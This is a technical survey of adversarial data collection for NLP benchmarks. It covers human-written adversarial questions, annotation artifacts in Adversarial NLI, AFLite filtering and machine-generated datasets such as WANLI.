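*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that questions people write to fool weak models can also fool stronger ones. It describes a spring 2023 competition in which skilled trivia writers tried to fool small question-answering models, including DistilBERT and T5, and systems that search for relevant passages. Answering one of the resulting questions required naming the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS". GPT-4 answered "Russia", while a person correctly answered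 "Putin".

Sung and colleagues estimated the skill of people and models from their answers, using a method from educational testing. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

p = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, γ measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then compared people of above-average skill with above-average models, in a group of models that ran up to GPT-4 and Llama 3. On the competition questions, people's chance of a correct answer was 17 percentage points higher. On two older collections of adversarial questions, one made for a fact-checking game and the other built from simple two-step questions, the models were ahead by 5 and 12 points.

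Questions written with weak models in the loop stayed difficult for far stronger models. But the weak models may have contributed little to that difficulty. The writers were experts, an editor revised their questions, and objections from expert players helped cut the set from 399 questions to 182. The questions were also newer than some of the comparison questions, so they had less time to go out of date.

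A dataset that is difficult because it targets one known weakness can lose that difficulty when a new generation of models arrives. PAWS tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs with nearly identical words. Earlier models struggled with it, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 models do no worse on PAWS than on ordinary paraphrase questions. The trivia questions may have stayed difficult for longer because their writers used many different tricks, including commonsense knowledge and chains of several facts, which no single improvement would overcome.

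## Does adversarial collection remove annotation artifacts or create new ones?

Adversarial collection reduces existing annotation artifacts and creates new ones. People trying to fool a model avoid the patterns it already exploits, which weakens those patterns in the data. But if a team keeps only the examples the model gets wrong, the same patterns can become evidence against the labels they used to predict. Adversarial writers also have habits that introduce new patterns. In the studies so far, old patterns have weakened much more than they have reversed. Even so, a model can predict many of Adversarial NLI's labels from the hypothesis alone.

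### How keeping only errors can reverse a cue

Adversarial collection can replace one annotation artifact with another. Suppose an ordinary NLI dataset has 100 hypotheses containing "not", of which 80 are contradictions and 20 are entailments. A model trained on this dataset answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not", so it gets the 20 entailments wrong. If a team keeps only those errors, "not" predicts entailment every time in the new dataset.

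| Dataset | Contradictions with "not" | Entailments with "not" | What "not" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | Contradiction, 80% of the time |
| Only the model's errors | 0 | 20 | Entailment, 100% of the time |
| Original plus 60 new errors | 80 | 80 | Nothing |
| Original plus 180 new errors | 80 | 200 | Entailment, 71% of the time |

A model trained only on the original model's errors would learn a new shortcut that is no better than the old one. It would score 100% on a test made of such errors and the original model would score zero, although neither uses the premise.

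Adding 60 more such entailments to the original 100 examples would balance the cue. This is a reason both to mix adversarial examples with ordinary ones and to retrain the adversary. Without retraining, the adversary keeps mislabeling entailments that contain "not", so writers can keep earning bonuses for them long after the data are balanced. In the balanced mixture, "not" doesn't predict either label, so the trick no longer works reliably on an adversary retrained on that mixture.

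Real models combine many cues, and few teams train only on examples that a model got wrong. Adversarial test sets usually do contain only such examples, as do the training sets of *Beat the AI*, so reversed cues would probably appear mainly in these sets.

### Old cues became weaker

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* compares artifacts in data that three groups wrote about the same ten paragraphs. For each group, the team trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone and tested it on other hypotheses from that group. The team also counted how many of the hypotheses that shared more than 90% of their words with the paragraph were entailments. The table includes the overall share of each label because a model can score well by guessing the more common label.

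| Percentage | No model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Share of "not entailed", the more common label | 58.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Difference | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Entailments among high-overlap hypotheses | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| Entailments among all hypotheses | 41.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| Difference | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, the dynamic data's advantage on the hypothesis-only measure shrinks from 5.7 points to 1.8, but the word-overlap result becomes stronger. Hypotheses that reused the paragraph's words were considerably more likely than others to be entailments in the ordinary data, but barely more likely in the dynamic data. So dynamic collection nearly removed the word-overlap cue, and neither kind of adversarial data reversed it.

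The hypothesis-only scores in this experiment are hard to interpret because, with only ten paragraphs, a model can learn many of the facts from the labeled hypotheses. Some of the 75.4% score therefore comes from learning those facts rather than from annotation artifacts. Scores on the adversarial hypotheses may have been lower partly because those hypotheses involved less obvious facts.

In question answering, the corresponding cue is word overlap between a question and its passage. The adversarial questions that Bartolo and colleagues collected for *Beat the AI* had less of it than SQuAD's. But writers in all three adversarial groups saw both the model's answers and advice to avoid words from the passage, so we can't tell from this study how much each reduced the overlap.

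Adversarial NLI tests more directly whether old cues still work. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI. It scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MultiNLI, but only 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three adversarial rounds, where chance is 33%. These near-chance scores suggest that the old cues had mostly cancelled out. If the cues had fully reversed, as in the invented example, the scores would have been close to zero.

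That result applies only to the test sets, and the training data may still contain the old artifacts. When Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model only on Adversarial NLI, it scored 47.0% on SNLI and 51.9% and 54.5% on the two halves of MultiNLI's development data. Those scores are well above chance, so some of what the model learned from adversarial hypotheses also predicts labels in ordinary datasets. This could be because most of the training examples failed to fool the adversary, perhaps partly because they contained familiar cues. The model may also have learned to treat implausible statements as contradictions, which would work to some extent on any NLI dataset.

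### Adversarial NLI has cues of its own

A hypothesis-only model does much better on the adversarial tests once its training data include Adversarial NLI. "All data" in the table means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI.

| What RoBERTa trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypotheses only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| All data, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
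| All data, both sentences | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

In round 1 of ANLI, seeing the premise as well as the hypothesis raises RoBERTa's accuracy by 24 points. In rounds 2 and 3, it raises accuracy by less than three points, so nearly all of RoBERTa's advantage over random guessing comes from the hypothesis, which shouldn't reveal the label on its own.

Nie and colleagues considered two reasons why even the best models did no better on the tests than a guess based on the hypothesis alone. Either the tests were very difficult or the training data were poor. They ruled out poor training data because RoBERTa had done well on MultiNLI after training only on Adversarial NLI, and they concluded that the tests were very difficult.

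The difficulty of the tests can explain why the full model scores so low, but not why the hypothesis-only model scores 10 to 16 points above chance. If the tests were hard but had no artifacts, both models would score about 33%. Nie and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they accept that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses.

Later results support the other half of their reply. The test sets for rounds 2 and 3 consist of examples that had fooled RoBERTa models even when the models were given the premise. ALBERT later reached 58.6% on round 2 and 53.4% on round 3, more than ten points above the hypothesis-only scores, and Gemini 2.0 Flash has since done better still. The premises evidently contain the information needed to answer many of these examples, but RoBERTa was unable to use it.

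In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) audited ten NLI datasets for labels that a model can predict from one sentence. They trained a separate model on each dataset, and their results allow a comparison between Adversarial NLI and ordinary data. The last column shows the hypothesis-only model's improvement over guessing as a share of the full model's improvement. To make CAugNLI, people edited SNLI examples so that the label changed.

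| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Always guessing the commonest label | Both sentences | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.6 | 33.8 | 90.6 | 67% |
| MultiNLI (one of two tests) | 60.9 | 36.5 | 88.3 | 47% |
| Adversarial NLI | 48.2 | 33.5 | 54.0 | 72% |
| CAugNLI | 39.0 | 33.9 | 84.7 | 10% |

Saxon and colleagues emphasize a different ratio, hypothesis-only accuracy divided by full accuracy, which is 89% for Adversarial NLI and 79% for SNLI. This ratio makes Adversarial NLI look worse than it is, because the full model does so poorly there that guessing alone would reach 62% of its accuracy, compared with 37% on SNLI.

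Adversarial NLI is better than SNLI by one measure and the worst of these four datasets by the other. Seeing only the hypothesis lets a model beat guessing by about 15 points on Adversarial NLI, compared with 38 on SNLI. But RoBERTa could use so little of the premise that the hypothesis still accounts for most of its performance on Adversarial NLI. For someone using the dataset as a test, the 15 points matter more, since the ratio has fallen as stronger models have raised the full score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's noun-deletion test also favours Adversarial NLI, since models that answer directly lost more of their performance on it than on MultiNLI.

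More rounds of adversarial collection did not clearly remove the artifacts that let a model predict labels from the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues report that hypothesis-only accuracy fell from round to round. Saxon and colleagues' figures imply accuracy of about 51% in round 1 and 48% in rounds 2 and 3, so in their audit the decline stopped after round 2.

### What the cues might be

Negation is a well-known sign of contradiction in ordinary NLI data, and Nie and colleagues suggested that contradictions might have more negation in their dataset too. But when Williams and colleagues counted the most common words in the development sets, "not" appeared most often in the hypotheses of entailments. Of its 252 uses in hypotheses, 63 were in contradictions, 63 in neutral examples and, by subtraction, 126 in entailments. (The printed row for entailments repeats the neutral row by mistake,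 but the paper's combined counts for premises and hypotheses also give 126.) One would expect this skew towards entailment if the adversaries had taken "not" as a sign of contradiction.

This reversed cue is real but much weaker than the one in the invented example. Guessing "entailment" whenever "not" appears would be right half the time instead of a third. Over 3,200 development examples, that adds about 42 correct answers, or 1.3 percentage points, so most of the hypothesis-only advantage must come from elsewhere.

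Some annotation artifacts may come from the kind of reasoning an example needs. Only about one in six development examples that involve numerical reasoning is neutral in round 1, rising to about a quarter by round 3. A date or an age in the hypothesis is therefore evidence against the neutral label. By contrast, about half of the examples that need outside knowledge or a judgment of plausibility are neutral.

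These patterns are probably not all artifacts. Arithmetic tends to determine whether a statement is true, and readers often consider what is plausible when the passage neither supports nor rules out a claim. Careful writers who weren't trying to fool a model might well produce similar patterns. The reasoning labeled in the error analysis may also depend on both sentences, so the analysis can't show how much a model would learn from the hypothesis alone.

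Williams and colleagues also suspect that the passages influenced people's choice of words. Common words include "one", "first", "new" and "best" in the passages, and "two", "last", "old" and "least" in the hypotheses. Replacing a word with its near-opposite is a quick way to write a new statement. Writing against a live model discourages this only if the model already handles such substitutions well.

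### Which questions people stop asking

Question answering is less prone to the hypothesis-only problem. Bartolo and colleagues started from SQuAD partly because models do badly on it when they are given only the question or only the passage. The clearest side effect of adversarial writing is that people ask different kinds of questions.

Kaushik and colleagues provide the best evidence because they assigned writers at random. The table shows the share of several question types in their development sets, which had 1,130 questions for BERT and 1,456 for ELECTRA. "Any attempt" is a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, including those that failed to fool the model.

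| Adversary and question type | Standard writing | Any attempt | Only questions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "what" | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| BERT, "who" | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| BERT, "when" | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| ELECTRA, "what" | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| ELECTRA, questions about dates | 15% | 11% | 6% |

Kaushik and colleagues think the models were good at finding dates and names, so writers learned not to ask for them. The middle column separates this change in behaviour from the effect of discarding questions that the model answered correctly. With BERT as the adversary, the standard set contained 148 "when" questions, the full set of adversarial attempts contained 103, and the successful attempts contained 50. Writers' choices account for a little under half of the drop, and discarding accounts for the rest.

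Dates became rarer with both adversaries, but writers asked more numerical questions only against BERT. In *Beat the AI*, adversarial writers also asked fewer "when" questions, and fewer of the answers were dates, names or numbers. They asked more "which", "where" and "why" questions, and answers averaged 3.2 words in the RoBERTa set, compared with 2.6 in SQuAD.

A shortage of "when" questions gives a model less practice with something users often ask, but it isn't an annotation artifact because it doesn't give away any answers. The few "when" questions that remain may also be unusual. If a passage contains only one date, a competent model will nearly always find it, so the questions the model gets wrong probably come from passages where the obvious date is wrong. A model trained on these alone could learn to avoid the obvious date, a reversed cue much like the one for "not". This might help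 explain why training on questions that BERT got wrong lowered scores on ordinary ones, but none of these studies tested for it.

The bonus also encouraged trick questions that no ordinary user would ask. Despite instructions not to ask about the structure of the passage, one writer asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in it. Checkers removed most such questions, but some remain in the final data.

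### When does a single-word cue count as an artifact?

Under the definition used so far, it is unclear whether some cues count as artifacts. For example, "amazing" really is more common in positive film reviews, so it isn't obvious that a model is wrong to use it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict answer. They argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. If there are two labels and x is the presence of some word, the requirement is

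p(label | x) = 0.5 for every word x

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and so judges the whole review. They accept that the word is a useful clue if the only goal is to sort real reviews accurately, but claim that a model's use of it doesn't show that the model understands how people express an opinion.

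They then model how biased data arise. Imagine that a writer thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever an example pairs a certain word with the less expected label, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Half of the original examples have the expected label and all of them survive. Of the other half, only a share 1 − r survives. Among the surviving examples with that word, the share with the expected label is therefore

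1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias, r is 0 and contradictions make up 50% of the examples with "not". In the invented dataset they make up 80%, so r is 0.75, meaning that writers dropped three in four of the entailments with "not" that they thought of. Keeping only the errors of a model that always answers "contradiction" is the same process in the opposite direction with r = 1, since it discards every contradiction with "not".

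The formula doesn't contain the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. It only makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure this with a standard test,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the observed share of the label among n uses of the word and p₀ is the share expected without bias. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and allowing for that many tests requires a z of about 5. With two labels, a word that appears 100 times would have to predict one of them 75% of the time to reach this level. A word that appears 10,000 times would need only 52.5%.

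The test picks out many ordinary words in SNLI that earlier analyses had missed. "For" and "to" are the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis, and "there" is the strongest sign of entailment. Models also pick up on such words. When Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained ALBERT model on single-word inputs, it gave "entailment" a probability 14.7 points higher, on average, for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could be different in full sentences.

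By this test, "not" is an artifact in Adversarial NLI. Of its 252 uses, 126 are in examples labeled entailment, compared with an expected share of one third. This gives a z of about 5.6, which exceeds even the threshold for SNLI's much larger vocabulary.

The strict definition is useful for testing whether a model understands language, but it is too strict as a general rule for training data. In their analysis of grammar, Gardner and colleagues find cases where a pair of words almost fully determines the right answer, and they don't count those as artifacts. They also concede that the choice of which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary. Checking one word at a time would miss the word-overlap cue, which depends on both sentences. Combinations of words could still predict the label even if no single word does, so a hypothesis-only model remains a valuable second check.

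Gardner and colleagues also consider whether hiring more writers would help. It does if the writers have different biases, which tend to cancel out, but not if they all share one. Adversarial collection could introduce a shared bias, because writers facing the same model have an incentive to exploit the same weaknesses. This is another argument for using several different adversaries.

### What edits can do

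People can make small changes to existing examples instead of writing new ones, then decide whether the label is still correct. Gardner and colleagues showed that this removes single-word cues if edits to each word change the label about half the time. The only other ways are to start with unbiased data or to change every feature in every example, which is impractical.

In the invented dataset, 80 of the 100 examples containing "not" are contradictions and 20 are entailments. Suppose editors keep "not" and change something else in each example. If the label changes in half of each group, 40 contradictions become entailments and 10 entailments become contradictions, which leaves 50 of each. If every edit changes the label, the edited examples contain 20 contradictions and 80 entailments, so "not" now predicts entailment. In that case, the labels are balanced only when the edited examples are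 combined with the originals.

Two existing sets of edited examples fit this account. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, edits changed the label about 43% of the time for the median word. Many words in the original questions correlated with one answer, but almost none had a detectable correlation after editing. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many single-word cues as the originals.

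CAugNLI also suggests that editing can produce a dataset with few artifacts. A model that saw only its hypotheses beat guessing by just 5 points, while a model that saw both sentences reached 84.7%. Adversarial NLI's hypotheses gave more clues to the label, and the dataset was far harder for the same kind of model, so a dataset doesn't have to be extremely difficult to have few artifacts. However, CAugNLI has only 8,300 training examples, compared with 163,000 in Adversarial NLI, so the hypothesis-only model had much less opportunity to learn subtle cues. Because people had edited CAugNLI's premises too, those also gave clues to the label, and a model that saw only the premises beat guessing by 8 points.

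Gardner and colleagues caution that their result assumes the chance of changing the label is unrelated to which words an editor changes, and they don't think human editors can achieve this. Someone who wants to reverse a label may add "not" each time, which creates a new cue. They recommend treating the half-and-half rule as a guideline and checking the word statistics as the data come in. They also suggest giving writers images or randomly chosen words as prompts, so that a passage has less influence on their wording.

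Kaushik and colleagues propose having writers edit existing questions until the model fails, which should keep the mix of question types closer to that of the original dataset. This would address the shortage of "who" and "when" questions, but keeping only the successful edits could still reverse a cue. A team using this method would also need to keep some unsuccessful edits and check how often the correct answer changes.

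## Can filtering or machine-written examples replace human adversaries?

Filtering does not reliably replace people who write examples to fool a live model, and machine-written examples have replaced only part of their work. Filtering out a dataset's easy examples raised some NLI scores but lowered scores in question answering and image recognition. The best machine-written NLI dataset beat Adversarial NLI on several outside tests and cost about a quarter as much, but people still had to label every example.

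### How AFLite decides what to delete

AFLite first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense problems. Earlier adversarial filtering needed a large pool of spare answers and retrained a large model at every step. AFLite needs neither. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* applies it to SNLI in six steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data, then set that tenth aside.
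2. Run the other examples through RoBERTa and store its final representation of each one, a list of numbers that summarizes the sentence pair.
3. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other part.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made.
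5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores are above a set threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If 20 linear classifiers predict an example's label and 19 get it right, its score is 0.95 and AFLite will probably delete it. The reasoning is that linear classifiers can use only simple patterns, so an example they nearly always get right may contain an annotation artifact. But the example may also just be easy. People's accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% before strict filtering to 77.8% on the examples that remained, so filtering also leaves a larger share of examples on which people disagree.

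### Most of the gain came from one test

The AFLite team trained RoBERTa separately on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on the 182,000 kept by a milder filter, and on a random 182,000. The table gives accuracy on HANS, the sentence pairs that expose word-overlap assumptions. The second and third columns cover two narrower versions of the assumption, where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words or a complete phrase from it.

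| Training data | Any shared words | Unbroken run | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random third | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered third | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

These are large gains from a third of the data, but they hardly extend beyond HANS. In seven other categories, including logic, world knowledge and misspelled words, RoBERTa averaged 68.5% with filtering and 68.4% without it. The HANS gains may also be less impressive than they look, because they were measured only on pairs whose correct answer is "not entailed". A model that had merely become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would also score higher on those pairs.

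Filtering also helped when the team trained RoBERTa further on each round of Adversarial NLI. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on round 1 (from 58.5% to 65.1%), but by only 0.8 points on round 2 and 2.7 points on round 3.

The HANS result did not recur with MultiNLI. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used AFLite to cut MultiNLI from 393,000 examples to 103,000. RoBERTa trained on the filtered set scored 73.7% on all of HANS, compared with 78.1% when trained on the full data and 71.2% when trained on a random 103,000 examples. By their figures, the average over eight outside tests was 60.1% with filtering, 60.4% with the full data and 58.1% with the random sample. Filtering was therefore a better way to shrink MultiNLI than random deletion, but it did not make the model more robust than training on the full dataset.

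### Filtering did harm outside NLI

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared filtering with other ways of changing the training data on three tasks. For question answering, they trained models on Natural Questions and tested them on six other MRQA datasets. For image classification, they trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested them on digits with different backgrounds, such as house numbers. The table shows average out-of-domain scores.

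| Change to training | NLI | Question answering | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| Add other existing datasets | 63.3 | 42.7 | 47.4 |
| Add automatic variations of the examples | 63.1 | 32.4 | 53.2 |
| Change the training method to reduce reliance on biases | 63.4 | 34.3 | 68.7 |
| Filter | 65.8 | 21.4 | 33.7 |

Filtering was the best option for NLI and by far the worst for the other two tasks. However, the NLI scores appear to be the same results reported in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, so they are not a second confirmation of AFLite. All ten scores behind the unfiltered average, and nine of the ten behind the filtered one, are identical to those in that paper.

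AFLite relies on classifying examples into fixed labels, so Gokhale and colleagues had to adapt it for question answering. They trained ten models, each on nine-tenths of the data, and had each guess the answers in the remaining tenth from the passage alone. They kept only the 10% of examples on which these guesses were worst. Exact match fell on all six outside datasets, including from 33.9% to 20.9% on BioASQ and from 28.6% to 19.6% on TextbookQA.

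Gokhale and colleagues attribute the losses to the filtered data being smaller and less varied. In a synthetic dataset of points arranged in circles, filtering removed the points that carried a misleading pattern but also emptied whole regions of the circles, so a model trained on the remaining points had no examples from those regions.

For digits, they also compared filtered selections with random selections of the same size. The random selections did better by only about one point on average across all sizes, while filtering out 90% of the data had lowered the score by 12 points. Most of that loss therefore came from having less data. They did not run this comparison for question answering, so filtering may have been no worse there than deleting 90% of the questions at random.

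The AFLite team's image results also suggest that the amount of training data matters. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image models find difficult, the team's best model scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 10.4% after training on a filtered 40%. Filtering probably hurts performance least when a dataset is large and repetitive, as SNLI is. RoBERTa lost only about four points on ordinary SNLI examples when trained on a random sixth of the data.

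### Machine-written adversarial questions

Writing new examples avoids the loss of data. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes a program that imitates human adversaries. The researchers trained BART, a text generator, on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the 30,000 adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*. BART then wrote questions to match given passages and answers. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on different sets of questions.

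| Training questions | Number | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, by people | 87,599 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| By BART, trained on SQuAD | 87,598 | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| By BART, trained on both kinds | 87,598 | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| By BART, after checking | 380,785 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
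| SQuAD and adversarial, by people | 117,599 | 86.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |

When the training sets were the same size, BART's imitations of both kinds of question were roughly as useful as ordinary human questions on the two hardest tests and less useful on the other two. They were much less useful than human adversarial questions. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored 51.5 and 39.9 on the last two tests after training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, well above its scores with almost nine times as many BART questions.

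Many of BART's questions didn't match their intended answers, so the researchers had six question-answering models check a larger set. They kept an answer if at least five models agreed with it, replaced it if at least two agreed on another, and otherwise usually discarded the question. This closed most of the gap, but RoBERTa still scored 6.6 and 8.3 points lower on the two hardest tests than when trained on a third as many human-written questions.

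Machine-written questions worked best as an addition to human ones. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 314,811 of them before training it on SQuAD and the human adversarial questions. In a randomized trial, people fooled this model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained only on the human questions. Training with machine-written questions also helped with ordinary questions, improving results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. Adding 1.5 million more questions about new passages raised the average on six of those datasets from 66.3 to 66.9, but people fooled the resulting model more often, 12.3% of the time.

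The final comparison had no model trained on an equal number of machine-written ordinary questions, so it can't show how much the adversarial style contributed. The method makes human adversarial data more useful but still depends on it, because it starts from 30,000 questions that people wrote.

### Suggesting questions to human writers

Bartolo and colleagues used a similar generator to suggest questions in *Models in the Loop*. Their results show why questions that expose a model's errors don't always make good training data.

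One group of writers had no model to fool, but first saw the suggested questions that ELECTRA had answered worst. Their questions fooled ELECTRA 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% for unaided writers who were trying to fool it. Yet a model trained on this group's questions did worse on MRQA than one trained on the unaided adversarial questions, and it scored 26.1 on the questions written against BERT, compared with 34.2.

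So adversarial writing seems to help because people try to outwit the model, and a list of questions the model fails on doesn't capture that effort. Kaushik and colleagues' randomized study likewise found that trying to fool a model mattered more than succeeding. Suggestions still helped people who were trying. Bartolo and colleagues report that, compared with unaided adversarial writing, suggestions at best made collection over 30% faster, raised the fooling rate more than fivefold and improved F1 by up to 6.1 points.

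### WANLI: new examples modelled on hard ones

In WANLI, a language model writes the examples and people judge them, reversing the usual roles. Liu and colleagues began with the quarter of MultiNLI that was most "ambiguous" for a RoBERTa model, meaning the probability it gave the right label changed most during training. For each of these examples, they found four others with the same label that RoBERTa represented similarly. They showed all five to a version of GPT-3 and asked for a new example with the same relationship.

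One group of examples involved percentages that add up to 100. In response, GPT-3 wrote an example that used the same kind of reasoning on a different topic. Its premise was "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and its hypothesis was "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

A program then kept the half of the new examples that looked most ambiguous. These had no confirmed label yet, so it measured how undecided RoBERTa had been about any label:

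σ = max over labels y of the standard deviation of p(y | x) across training epochs

Here p(y | x) is the probability RoBERTa assigned to label y for example x after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Two crowdworkers then labelled each example and could edit or reject it. This produced 107,885 examples, of which people had revised only 3.5%.

The table compares RoBERTa trained on WANLI with RoBERTa trained on human-written data. Diagnostics is a hand-built test of many linguistic phenomena.

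| Training data | Examples | Diagnostics | HANS | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 32.4 |
| MultiNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial NLI | 163,000 | 65.7 | 80.6 | 55.2 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7 | 89.3 | 41.1 |
| Adversarial NLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 56.6 |

Training on WANLI beat training on an equal amount of ordinary human data by 8 to 18 points. It also beat training on the larger Adversarial NLI on the two tests that came from neither dataset. When each dataset replaced part of MultiNLI, keeping the total at 393,000 examples, the mixture with WANLI did better on six of seven tests that came from neither dataset, all except fact-checking. The benefits also extended to T5, a model that was not used to make the data.

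It was also cheap. Workers received 12 cents per judgment and GPT-3 cost $678, which together come to roughly 27 cents per finished example before any platform fees. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at close to a dollar.

Training on WANLI works less well for ordinary examples. RoBERTa scored only 80.2% on MultiNLI after training on WANLI, while Nie and colleagues had reached 86.3% by training on Adversarial NLI alone. The two experiments used different training settings, but the six-point gap suggests that human adversarial data prepared models better for ordinary NLI. One likely reason is that only 15% of WANLI's examples are contradictions, compared with about a third of MultiNLI's.

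WANLI reduced annotation artifacts but did not eliminate them. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version, compared with 49.6% on the same amount of MultiNLI data. But GPT-3 introduced its own word patterns, so words such as "second" and "was" predicted labels for no obvious reason. It also used American settings more often, with 46% of the places mentioned being American, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

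Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the parts of their method separately. They did not build a comparison set in which GPT-3 imitated random MultiNLI examples instead of ambiguous ones, so the gains may come more from fresh text and careful labelling than from choosing hard examples.

### Learning which failures to train on

In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also automated the human part. A Llama 4 model writes hypotheses for premises from the training data, and the program selects those that a small RoBERTa model gets wrong. It then keeps an example only if three other language models all agree with the intended label. Finally, it clusters the remaining examples, and the clusters may correspond to problems such as negation or numbers.

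A small neural network called the policy chooses which clusters to use. It looks at properties of each cluster, such as its size, how badly RoBERTa does on it and how different it is from clusters chosen before. After RoBERTa has trained on a mixture of old examples and chosen failures, the policy receives a reward:

reward = gain on difficult examples − β₁ × loss on ordinary examples − β₂ × share of the data budget used

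The two β values set the weights of the penalties. Over several rounds, the policy learns to pick clusters that improve the model. The table compares its accuracy with that of simpler choices.

| Failures used for training | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Random clusters | 89.7 | 76.5 | 66.2 |
| Clusters with the largest errors | 91.0 | 78.5 | 69.7 |
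| Clusters chosen by the policy | 92.6 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

The gains extend beyond adversarial tests, and the largest is on MultiNLI, whose examples people wrote without trying to fool a model. But choosing clusters at random produces about two-thirds of that gain. The policy matters more on the other two tests, and it does better on every test than always choosing the clusters with the largest errors.

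Kazoom and colleagues' scores are hard to compare with those of other studies. They report that a small RoBERTa trained on SNLI gets 75% on Adversarial NLI before any of the new training. That needs an explanation, because a larger RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI got 32% in *WANLI*, and Nie and colleagues reported similar scores for theirs. Kazoom and colleagues also give two different MultiNLI scores, 50.0% and 68.4%, for what seems to be the same comparison with paraphrased examples. They report high scores on fact-checking, but don't show how the same models do without the selected failures. None of their comparisons use human adversarial data of equal size.

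### Hard examples are not always the best ones to choose

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested whether difficulty is a good way to select data for large language models. They compared five measures of difficulty on three multiple-choice datasets, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of the examples. Random selection was often as good as choosing the hardest examples, and sometimes better.

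Their explanation is coverage. They sorted each dataset into clusters of similar examples and compared the share of each cluster in the full data, P, with its share in the selection, Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so JSD is zero when the selection has the same mix as the full data. Random selections always had the lowest JSD. Higher JSD was associated with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Selection size could explain some of this association, because a larger selection both resembles the full data more and trains a better model.

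The more direct evidence is that choosing one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty, did at least about as well as random selection. It was the best method for small selections from Tülu 3, a highly varied set of assistant training data. Gokhale and colleagues found the same weakness in AFLite, and adversarial writers can produce it too when they all target the same model's weak spot.

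Training on hard examples worked much better than training on easy ones in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), which tested how often a translation system used the required technical terms. With the amount of data fixed, accuracy rose from 78.7% with all easy examples to 89.9% with all hard ones. Replacing a quarter of the easy examples with hard ones achieved 71% of that gain. The gain was largest for Russian, which was missing from the terminology training data. For German, a mixture with 75% hard examples did slightly better than hard examples alone.

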